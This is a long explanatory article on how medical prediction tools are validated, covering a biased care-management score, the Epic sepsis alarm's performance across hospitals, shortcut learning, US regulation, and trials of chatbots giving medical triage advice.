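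The experiment succeeded, but that does not mean the product hospitals use had changed. In 2019, the researchers were working unpaid with the developer on a better label for a future version, and they hoped other companies would follow. Scientific American asked eight of the largest American health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries to comment on the findings, and all declined.

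### Auditing a label when every label is flawed

The study's method can also be used as a guardrail, called a label audit. The auditor states in words what the score should predict, finds a measure of it that was not used in training, and compares that measure between groups of people with the same score. If the groups match on the training label but differ on the independent measure, the label is probably at fault. Obermeyer told Scientific American that developers should run such basic audits before a product "touches a real patient".

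Replacing cost with one of the independent measures may only swap one distortion for another, because those measures are flawed too. A count of chronic conditions includes only those that a doctor has diagnosed, and Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year against 4.94). A laboratory result exists only if somebody ordered the test. Even grading hospitals by death and readmission rates, which look more reliable, penalises those that serve poor or non-White patients. Police data has a similar problem, since arrests depend partly on where officers look for crime.

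Obermeyer and colleagues accept much of this. They write that health has many dimensions and no single, precise measure. They reply that developers have to choose some label anyway, and that the choice has large effects even among labels that all seem defensible. They want developers to work hard on better labels, as companies already do when they predict what consumers will buy.

The reply is convincing for this score. An audit can rely on an imperfect measure as long as the measure's errors would not create the gap it finds. If Black patients were less likely to be diagnosed, the count of conditions would understate how sick they were, so the true gap was probably larger than the reported one. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed a gap in the same direction. An audit would be much less persuasive if its only independent measure exaggerated the problem, or if different measures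 disagreed.

Access is a more practical obstacle, because most commercial scores are proprietary and outside researchers rarely see how they work. This team had the model's inputs, its outputs, the label and the patients' medical records. An insurer with only claims data would have diagnoses and bills but might have no test results to check them against.

### The American rule on decision support tools

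Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under it that includes a section on software, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (45 CFR 92.210). The 2019 study was one reason for concern, but National Law Review traces the provision to possible bias in the tools that states used in their plans for rationing care during the COVID-19 pandemic.

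The section forbids hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations to discriminate through these tools. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify any tool with an input that measures a protected trait, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using it. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools* that the definition of these tools includes paper flowcharts and tools that determine eligibility for certain care, so it probably covers a care-management score. But the National Health Law Program (NHeLP), an advocacy group that supports the rule, says in *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* that many other tools used in health care fall outside the definition.

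The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, but the fault in the care-management score was in its label, the outcome it was trained to predict. A hospital would have had to identify the score because it used age and sex, but could then have checked those inputs without asking what the model predicted. A score that used only past bills might not trigger the duty, although the general ban would still apply.

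Organisations had until May 1, 2025 to comply. By then, according to the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*, HHS had removed several online compliance resources and begun a major reorganisation, which made its enforcement plans less clear. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule on gender identity. The ruling did not strike down Section 92.210, and HHS's *Notice of Vacatur* (2026) confirmed in June that the rule's other provisions "remain in force".

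A change to a different regulation may matter more. On July 23, 2026, HHS announced it was ending liability for disparate impact under its rules for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. The department will still consider statistical disparities, but only as evidence of intentional discrimination. According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, the change took effect immediately, without public comment, and applies only to Title VI. The Supreme Court had already ruled in 2001 that individuals could not sue over disparate impact under Title VI.

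Section 92.210 therefore remains in the regulations in late 2026, but it is unclear how far it would apply to a score like this one. Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so HHS could decide that the ban on discriminatory tools also covers only intentional discrimination. The care-management score would then be very hard to challenge, since the developer had excluded race and chosen an industry-standard label. When the Justice Department made a parallel change to its own Title VI rules, NHeLP warned that discriminatory effects in health care would become harder to identify and remedy.

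HHS justifies the change by arguing that liability for disparate impact pushed hospitals towards "racial balancing", or making decisions by race to improve their statistics. Repairing the care-management score did not involve making decisions by race. The researchers used race to find the error, but the relabelled model still did not use race as an input and applied the same formula to every patient.

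## A sepsis alarm used in hundreds of hospitals

Hospitals also use machine learning models for decisions that staff must make within hours. Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids saves lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, are also common in milder illnesses. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States involve sepsis, and cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths.

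Epic Systems sells the software that many American hospitals use to keep patient records. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which reads those records and gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When the score passes a threshold, a doctor or nurse who opens the patient's chart may see a warning. The first version was a logistic regression, the same simple method that the Pittsburgh team chose for pneumonia. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before any large independent test appeared.

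### How the first version performed elsewhere

Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, based on data from three sites. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 33% of the patients who had sepsis (its sensitivity), and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis (its positive predictive value).

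The alarm also performed poorly at other hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of the first version, covering 11 sites and 922,754 patients, and found an AUC of 0.65. Even within one network of nine hospitals, results ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72. Performance does not always fall this much in outside tests. Epic's model for predicting sudden deterioration scored 0.79 in them, compared with 0.80 in Epic's own.

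The timing of the alarms was also poor. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston. When an alarm counted as correct only if sepsis followed within six hours, sensitivity was 14.7% and positive predictive value was 7.6%. In about half of the 2,253 visits with both an alarm and sepsis, the alarm came after the sepsis had begun.

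### Antibiotic orders, weak labels and unfamiliar patients

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists three likely causes of the first version's poor results: its use of antibiotics as an input, its labels, and differences between hospitals.

Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at 2 p.m. and orders antibiotics ten minutes later. The order enters the record, the model's score jumps at 2:15, and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at 5 p.m. The jump counts as nearly three hours' warning, even though it came from the doctor's own order. A test can remove this advantage by counting only the scores from before staff first acted on a suspicion of sepsis, since only those could have given them new information.

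The labels were weak because no single blood test identifies sepsis, so developers have to build a label from other records. According to Ostermayer and colleagues, Epic classified patients in its original data partly by their level of lactic acid, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Outside researchers mostly use a newer definition called Sepsis-3, which requires signs of failing organs around the time staff take a sample to check for infection and start antibiotics. That label is also a proxy, because it includes only patients whom staff suspected of having an infection.

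The results depend considerably on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues tested the second version of the model on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts, using three official or widely used definitions. The share of visits with sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%, and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94, although the patients and scores were the same.

The third cause is distribution shift. A new hospital may have a different base rate of sepsis, which changes the positive predictive value. It may also have more patients for whom the model predicts poorly, such as people who develop sepsis after weeks in hospital with several other illnesses. Or the same entry in the record may mean something different. If one hospital tests lactic acid in everyone with a fever and another only in patients close to collapse, an order for the test indicates a much higher risk at the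 second. Moving the threshold can partly compensate for a different base rate, but a difference in what the entries mean requires refitting the model.

### Shortcut learning

The alarm's use of antibiotic orders is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that accompanies the label in its training data but does not help with the real task. Medical images contain many possible shortcuts because scanners and hospitals leave traces on them that are unrelated to disease.

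In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. They found that neural networks could recognise which hospital system an image came from and use that instead of signs of pneumonia.

A model can score well on a held-out test just by recognizing which hospital an X-ray came from. In an invented example, hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 X-rays, of which 300 from A and 10 from B show pneumonia. A model that learned only to tell the hospitals apart, and ranked every image from A above every image from B, would have an AUC of 0.78 on the combined images. Within either hospital its AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance, because it cannot distinguish one patient's lungs from another's. Testing it on held-out images from the same two hospitals would not reveal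 this problem.

External validation often reveals shortcuts that a model has learned. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, researchers trained models to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, then tested them on images from other hospitals, where the models lost half of their predictive performance. The researchers had expected data from a single region to contain fewer shortcuts, but models trained on such data failed in the same way. A test at one outside hospital can still miss a shortcut that also works there, such as relying on antibiotic orders, which precede a sepsis diagnosis almost everywhere.

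### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, uses the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis as its label and lets each hospital refit the model to its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, according to figures from Epic that Wong and colleagues report. More than 100 health care organisations, many of which run several hospitals, were still using the first version.

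Wong and colleagues tested the second version of the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had each refitted it. To compare the systems fairly, they set the threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
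| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version was better than the old one on every measure at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. After adjusting for how common sepsis was in each group, the researchers found no sign that the new version worked much better or worse for any age, sex, race or ethnicity.

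Most alarms were still false. At Michigan, 10,000 stays would include 410 with sepsis. The model would flag 246 of these (60%), along with about 1,630 (17%) of the 9,590 stays without sepsis. Of the 1,876 flagged stays, 13% would therefore involve sepsis, a share called the positive predictive value. Over the four months of the Michigan study, this works out to about 50 flagged patients a day, of whom six or seven had sepsis.

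Thresholds vary between hospitals, so copying one from elsewhere is risky. A hospital that used Emory's threshold of 37 could miss far more cases than it expected, while one that used Michigan's 14 could get an overwhelming number of alarms. Hospitals cannot work out the right threshold from the model's scores alone, because a score of 37 does not mean a 37% risk.

These figures also leave out some patients with sepsis. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour of a visit unless a blood count was available, because such scores had proved unreliable. The study therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour without a blood count. They made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, with the highest share at Michigan. If they counted as missed, Michigan's sensitivity would fall from 60% to about 42%. That is a harsh way to score a model meant to give advance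 warning, but it is relevant to hospitals that expect the alarm to detect sepsis when patients arrive.

The second version depends less on doctors' suspicions than the first did. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before staff first ordered antibiotics, a lactic acid test or a sample to look for infection, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues saw no drop when they discarded scores from after the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures. But discarding scores from after the first lactic acid test cut the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75, so some of the model's accuracy may still come from signs that a doctor is worried.

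### Counting stays or counting predictions

A patient in hospital for a week receives 672 scores. Most studies reduce these to one result per stay, which makes the model look much better than it does when each score is evaluated separately.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the alarm's second version both by hospital stay and by hourly prediction, using the same 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. When each stay counted once, the AUC was 0.86 and the positive predictive value was 14.5%, or about six false alarms for each true one. When the researchers checked the recent scores every hour and looked for sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and the positive predictive value was about 4%, or 24 false alarms for each true one.

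The model looks better when researchers count stays rather than hours, for several reasons. For patients who developed sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score in the eight hours before it began, so they did not count a false alarm three days earlier. For everyone else they took the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those patients left within about five hours, so the model had little time to make a mistake. By contrast, the typical patient with sepsis stayed for almost a week. The hourly method also requires predicting which patients will develop sepsis in the next eight hours, which is harder than predicting who will develop it at some point, and the base rate for any given eight hours is much lower.

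The fall to 0.62 is probably larger than most hospitals would see, because Tuttle and colleagues used the model as Epic ships it, without refitting it to local patients. Every site in Wong and colleagues' study had refitted the model, and its AUC was between 0.75 and 0.85 when each prediction was counted over a 12-hour horizon. Even so, staff would have had to check 21 to 35 alarms to find one case of sepsis.

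The most relevant figure depends on how the hospital uses the score. Counting hospital stays is reasonable if a nurse reviews a watch list once a shift, since the nurse needs the right patients to be on it. The lower figures are more relevant for a doctor whose screen fills with warnings, because the doctor has to deal with each alarm separately.

### Local tests, silent alarms and models that abstain

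The studies of both versions recommend that hospitals test the model on their own patients before relying on it, a step called local validation. The Boston-area hospitals and Mass General Brigham ran the model silently, recording its scores without showing them to staff. A silent test does not affect treatment, and it shows how many alarms a given threshold would produce. It can also uncover problems that an average hides. In Tuttle and colleagues' study, the model at a threshold of 25 wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of patients under 34 but 32% of those over 69. However, a silent test requires analysts and several months of data, and many hospitals adopt such tools without running one.

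Staff who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss them all, a problem called alert fatigue. Hospitals often respond by silencing repeat alarms for a patient, typically for several hours. Wong and colleagues calculated that an eight-hour silence would greatly reduce the number of alarms, but most of the rest would still be false. More worryingly, Tuttle and colleagues found that their hourly AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53 with an eight-hour silence. Alarms are most common soon after admission, and patients who later develop sepsis often set off false ones. If a patient triggers a false alarm at 8 a.m. and starts to deteriorate at 1 p.m., the system stays quiet until 4 p.m. A hospital could let a sharp rise in the score override the silence, though this would cause some extra alarms.

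Another guardrail is abstention, where a model gives no answer when it is too unsure. Ignoring scores from the first hour without a blood count is a crude form of it. More refined systems withhold any answer below a chosen level of confidence. *Available Guardrails*, by Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), works out how much data it takes to show that the remaining answers are reliable. If a hospital wants to certify that at least 90% of a model's answers are correct, and the true figure is 95%, it needs 179 answered cases with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of succeeding. To certify 50 groups of patients separately, it needs 450 cases in each. If the true figure is 91%, it needs 13,407 in each, because 91% is harder to distinguish from 90% than 95% is.

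The calculation assumes that future patients resemble those in the test, so a certificate can fail under distribution shift. Requiring 90% certainty is a more basic problem for sepsis, because the alarm would then rarely sound. Even at 60% sensitivity, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients have sepsis. Abstention also helps only if someone then checks the patient, but a blank screen could easily reassure a busy nurse as much as a low score would.

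### The FDA's line between advice and devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. In 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, and must support a professional's decision instead of dictating it. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation.

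The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a March presentation by two FDA officials, lists software that detects sepsis from patient records and alerts staff as an example of a device. The officials' reason was automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions, which gets worse when there is no time to consider other information. Urgency alone can determine whether the agency enforces its device rules. It does not intend to enforce them against software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble from facts such as weight and blood pressure, but it does if the same software predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. It also does not plan to enforce them against software that recommends a specific antibiotic from a patient's symptoms and history, much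 as MYCIN did.

Lawyers have criticised this approach. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not defined when a decision is "time-critical". Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that the agency supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. Neither criticism matters much for sepsis alarms, since the FDA names sepsis explicitly. But guidance only sets out how the agency reads the law, and hospitals were already using Epic's model widely. Evidence on that model also suggests staff may be at least as likely to ignore its alarms as to trust them too much.

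A medical device's maker usually needs a new FDA review before making a significant change, a rule that suits a pacemaker better than a model that hospitals refit. Since December 2022, the law has allowed a maker to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new review each time. The agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024. A plan could suit the refitting of a sepsis model at each new hospital, but it covers only products that go through FDA review and only changes that the maker foresaw.

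### The disappearing label

A separate rule covers software for health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies this software, and hospitals need certified products to take part in some Medicare programmes. A rule published in January 2024 added requirements for predictive tools (ONC, 2024). Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to show users 31 facts about the tool, including who built and funded it, what data it was trained on, how its developers validated it and how well it performs. Developers also have to manage the tool's risks.

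Both duties end on December 28, 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). ONC removed them in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a deregulatory rule finalised in October. ONC had proposed cutting 34 of its 60 certification requirements. The final rule cuts only 14, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but it still removes the label for predictive tools.

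ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened these labels, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of such tools was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Most public comments on the labels opposed removing them. Some commenters replied that the actual readers were the hospital committees that buy and oversee software. That seems right, because a page about training data is useful to a committee choosing a threshold but not to a nurse with a deteriorating patient.

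However, a label for the first sepsis model could have accurately reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 at three sites without indicating that it would be 0.63 at Michigan. The label's main benefit would have been to prompt a committee to ask how those sites differed from its own hospital. Committees can still write the 31 items into their purchase contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, although a small hospital may have little power to insist on them.

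### What monitoring misses

Hospitals that keep using an alarm need to check it regularly, usually by recalculating measures such as the AUC every week or month. Dutta and colleagues did this for nearly six months of scores hidden from staff and found no decline. Once staff can see the alarms, these measures become harder to interpret, because the alarms affect the records used to judge them.

Suppose an alarm sounds for a patient whose kidneys are failing for a reason other than sepsis. The doctor takes a blood sample and starts antibiotics as a precaution. The patient may now meet the Sepsis-3 definition, so the false alarm counts as a true one. An alarm can also lead to such prompt treatment that the patient's organs never begin to fail, in which case a correct alarm counts as a false one. This is the same problem that made asthma look protective in the pneumonia records. The two effects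 push the alarm's measured accuracy in opposite directions, so stable figures do not prove that it is working.

If the hospital later refits the model to these records, it creates a feedback loop. Wong and colleagues looked for signs of distortion and found that sepsis was no more common after the second version arrived than before. But all four health systems had been using the first version's alarms until then, so the comparison shows only that changing versions made little difference to the labels. The alarms could have been affecting the labels for years. Testing both versions silently would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals depended on the alarms for patient care.

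Monitoring also misses patients whom nobody suspected of having sepsis. A person who dies of sepsis but had no sample taken and received no antibiotics does not meet the definition, so the hospital counts the absence of an alarm as correct. An alarm could help these patients the most. To find them, doctors have to read a sample of records, including those of patients who were never flagged, and few automatic dashboards can replace that review.

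### Whether the alarms save lives

Accuracy alone does not determine whether an alarm helps, because staff may ignore it or have already begun treatment, and even a mediocre alarm might help by prompting a second look. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure the alarm's effect on deaths, which they say still needs research.

The most encouraging large result comes from a different system, TREWS. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. After adjustment for differences between patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 18.7%, when a clinician confirmed the alarm within three hours. But clinicians were not randomly assigned to respond quickly or slowly. Quick responses may have been more common on well-staffed wards or for patients with obvious symptoms, and either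 factor could improve survival without the alarm.

Randomised trials avoid this problem. Tarabichi and colleagues published a small one in 2022, in a single emergency department, and found that patients received antibiotics sooner when doctors and pharmacists saw a sepsis alarm. Detecting a change in deaths takes many more patients. The TREWS figures imply that the death rate fell from about 17.6% to 14.3%, and by a standard calculation a trial would need roughly 1,900 patients with sepsis in each group to detect that reliably. The true effect of switching on an alarm may well be smaller, and a trial would then need to be larger. Even so, Emory's six hospitals recorded 1,880 cases of sepsis in two months, so a big health system could enrol enough patients for the 1,900-per-group trial in about four months.

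## Chatbots asked for medical advice

A hospital testing a sepsis alarm knows what the score should predict and which entries in the record it uses. A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT has no single prediction to check and no fixed set of inputs. Chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous quantities of text to predict the next word. Developers usually then train them further on people's judgements of which answers are better. The next word and the preferred answer are each a kind of label, but neither records whether a patient was ill. Users can type anything, and the chatbot could respond with a diagnosis, a question, some reassurance or all three.

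External validation is therefore hard even to define. The tester has to choose a use, select the cases and their wording, and find a way to grade written answers as right or wrong. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends starting from familiar questions, such as what the research question is and what counts as a correct answer. That is sensible, but the results apply only to the use the tester chose. A chatbot that handles clearly written paragraphs about chest pain may do badly when a parent types half a sentence about a rash.

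### A trial with members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, first released by Bean, Payne and colleagues in 2025 and later published in Nature Medicine, tested chatbots together with the people using them. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering in each scenario.

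The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the UK to respond as if they were at home with the symptoms. They randomly assigned each person to one of three language models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would. Most of the control group used internet search or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

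| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants did much worse than the models they used. In every chatbot group, fewer than 34.5% of responses named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% chose the right course of action. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot groups, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

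On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when tested alone and in about 69% of conversations with participants, but at most 34% of the participants' own answers included one. The drop from 95% to 69% was partly due to what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant supplied more later. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

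The second drop was larger. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports a similar result from a much smaller experiment, in which five physicians gave clearly different ratings to different chatbots' medical answers, while ten laypeople rated them all favourably.

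Tests without human participants would have missed most of this. The models often scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions, including in several cases where fewer than 20% of participants succeeded. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

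The trial ran in late 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best ones. The participants also had to imagine their symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe them more fully, or might panic and leave out more. Newer models could reduce both drops by asking better questions and giving clearer advice, but higher exam scores alone would not show that they had done so.

### Testing a consumer health product

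In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested its triage, or judgement of how urgently someone needs care, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 variations, for 960 responses. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. It also advised seeing a doctor in about 65% of non-urgent cases, according to Digital Health Insights (2026).

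epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) notes that the product recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but that the odds of a less urgent recommendation were almost 12 times as high when a case played down the symptoms. This matters because people do play down their symptoms. In one case, the product described the danger of early respiratory failure in its explanation but recommended waiting.

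The 52% figure is weakly supported. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that it comes from 33 of 64 responses to variations on four cases, two of asthma and two of ketoacidosis. The test also made the chatbot answer with a letter from A (stay at home) to D (go to an emergency department now) and did not let it ask questions, which is not how people use a chatbot.

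Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the basic version of all 60 cases through six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original instructions, the models underrated the urgency of the four emergencies in 17% of responses. This rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely. It was 21% when the models received the same rewritten messages but had to answer with a letter.

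The more natural test produced the worse score, but much of the difference came from the marking. Every free-text answer that counted as an error told the patient to get care the same day. The graders had to choose between "within 24–48 hours" and "now" for this advice, and they chose the former. Also, 60% of the free-text answers made the level of urgency depend on something the patient should check or report. A doctor on the telephone would do much the same, but the test allowed only one message, so the graders could not give credit for it.

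In an earlier experiment by the same team, with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. The way a question is asked can change a chatbot's answer, whereas a sepsis alarm's score stays the same whichever definition of sepsis a hospital uses.

These results suggest that 52% is not a reliable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in ordinary use. They do not show that it is safe. The researchers could not test it because OpenAI did not offer it in their region. Also, an asthmatic who needs oxygen immediately may not survive the wait for a same-day appointment.

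### The Microsoft diagnostic study

Much stronger evidence of medical ability came in October 2026, when Microsoft published a study in Science of its MAI-DxO system. The system uses language models to simulate a panel of doctors who decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. The main test used 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, which publishes unusually difficult ones. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the project, explains that the human or AI making the diagnosis started with little information and had to request the rest from a "Gatekeeper", another language model that held the full case file.

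MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83% of these cases, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports. General physicians reached it in 36% with textbooks and online references and in 22% without them. The study did not include specialist teams, to whom a general physician might send such patients, but the system also did better on more typical cases from emergency departments, by 80% to 47%. Having to ask for each fact made the test more realistic than an exam. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," Dominic King of Microsoft says in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

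These results are compatible with those of Bean and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Microsoft tested a system that chose the questions, got accurate answers from a complete file and gave the final diagnosis itself. Bean and colleagues tested people who chose what to mention, perhaps without knowing what was important, and then had to decide what to believe. Both drops in their trial happened at points where Microsoft's test had no patient. The models were also separated by about two years of rapid progress, so nobody can tell from these studies how much of the gap a current chatbot would close.

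A system that asks good questions should lose less information at the start of a conversation. Microsoft plans to test this at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. The study would be a considerable advance on simulated cases, but it would not show what patients do with the advice when they are alone at home, with no physician making a separate assessment.

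### Testing with users and sending people to emergency care

Bean and colleagues want developers to test health chatbots on a wide range of real users before releasing them. Ranji (2026), in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, similarly argues that performance in real-world triage is what counts. Large companies can run such tests. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes one that researchers offered to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health app. The test compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions of an assistant that guides people step by step through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians judged the assistants' conversations more comprehensive than the chatbot's and about equally safe, and their users more often felt prepared.

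Feeling prepared is a weak measure because laypeople rate most chatbot answers favourably. It is also safer to use a chatbot to prepare for an appointment than to decide whether to make one. A trial of chatbots for that decision would need to record whether people went to the right place for care, and developers would have to repeat it as their models changed, which now happens every few months.

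Another guardrail is automatic escalation: when a chatbot detects signs of an emergency, it stops discussing possible causes and tells the user to get help. Emergencies are rare, however, so false alarms can outnumber correct warnings. If 100 of every 10,000 health conversations involve an emergency, a rule with a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 10% will tell 1,085 users to get emergency help, of whom 95 need it.

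A chatbot's stated confidence is a poor guide to when a case should be escalated. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 95.6% of the chatbots' 1,665 confidence ratings were high, including the ratings for all 23 emergencies that they judged to be less urgent.

Developers can also go back to models with a fixed set of outputs. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested 16 models that assign a probability to each of several levels of urgency instead of writing an answer. The best one agreed with existing triage software in only 56.1% of 10,000 real cases. For spotting emergencies from a few early answers, however, the best AUC was 0.87. With a 5% margin of error, the model could decide whether about half of users had an emergency, and the rest would continue with the full set of questions.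 Bontrup concludes that such models could shorten symptom checks but should not replace the existing software. The models don't offer the open conversation that attracts people to chatbots, but a tester can calculate their sensitivity.

### Chatbots that disclaim medical use

American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA judges intent largely by what the maker says about the product, but it can also consider the product's design and distribution. A company that describes its chatbot as a general assistant and tells users to consult a doctor therefore stays mostly outside the device rules, even if many people ask it about chest pain. OpenAI says that even ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. In 2023 the British regulator, the MHRA, similarly said that a general-purpose language model is unlikely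 to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it.

A disclaimer is not a complete defence, since a regulator could decide that a product's design contradicts it. But the rules still give companies a reason to promise less. A firm that builds a symptom checker and describes it accurately may have to prove that it works, while a firm whose chatbot answers the same questions can avoid that by making more modest claims. Limiting what companies claim protects people from false advertising, but it doesn't change what people ask chatbots.

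Several states have passed laws of their own, mostly about mental health. Illinois passed one of the strictest in August 2025. It forbids companies to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. It also forbids therapists to leave treatment decisions to AI, though they can still use it for administrative work. Nevada bars AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide mental health care, and Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human.

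Since January 2026, California has barred AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. Another California law requires operators of companion chatbots, which people use for company and emotional support, to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. The law addresses a weakness that Ramaswamy and colleagues found in ChatGPT Health, which displayed its crisis messages inconsistently.

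These laws are easiest to apply to a product that calls itself a therapist, and they have much less effect on a general chatbot that someone asks about a headache or a bad week. Disclosure also does not solve the problem Bean and colleagues found. Their participants knew they were talking to a machine, and one still explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

### The cost of withholding advice

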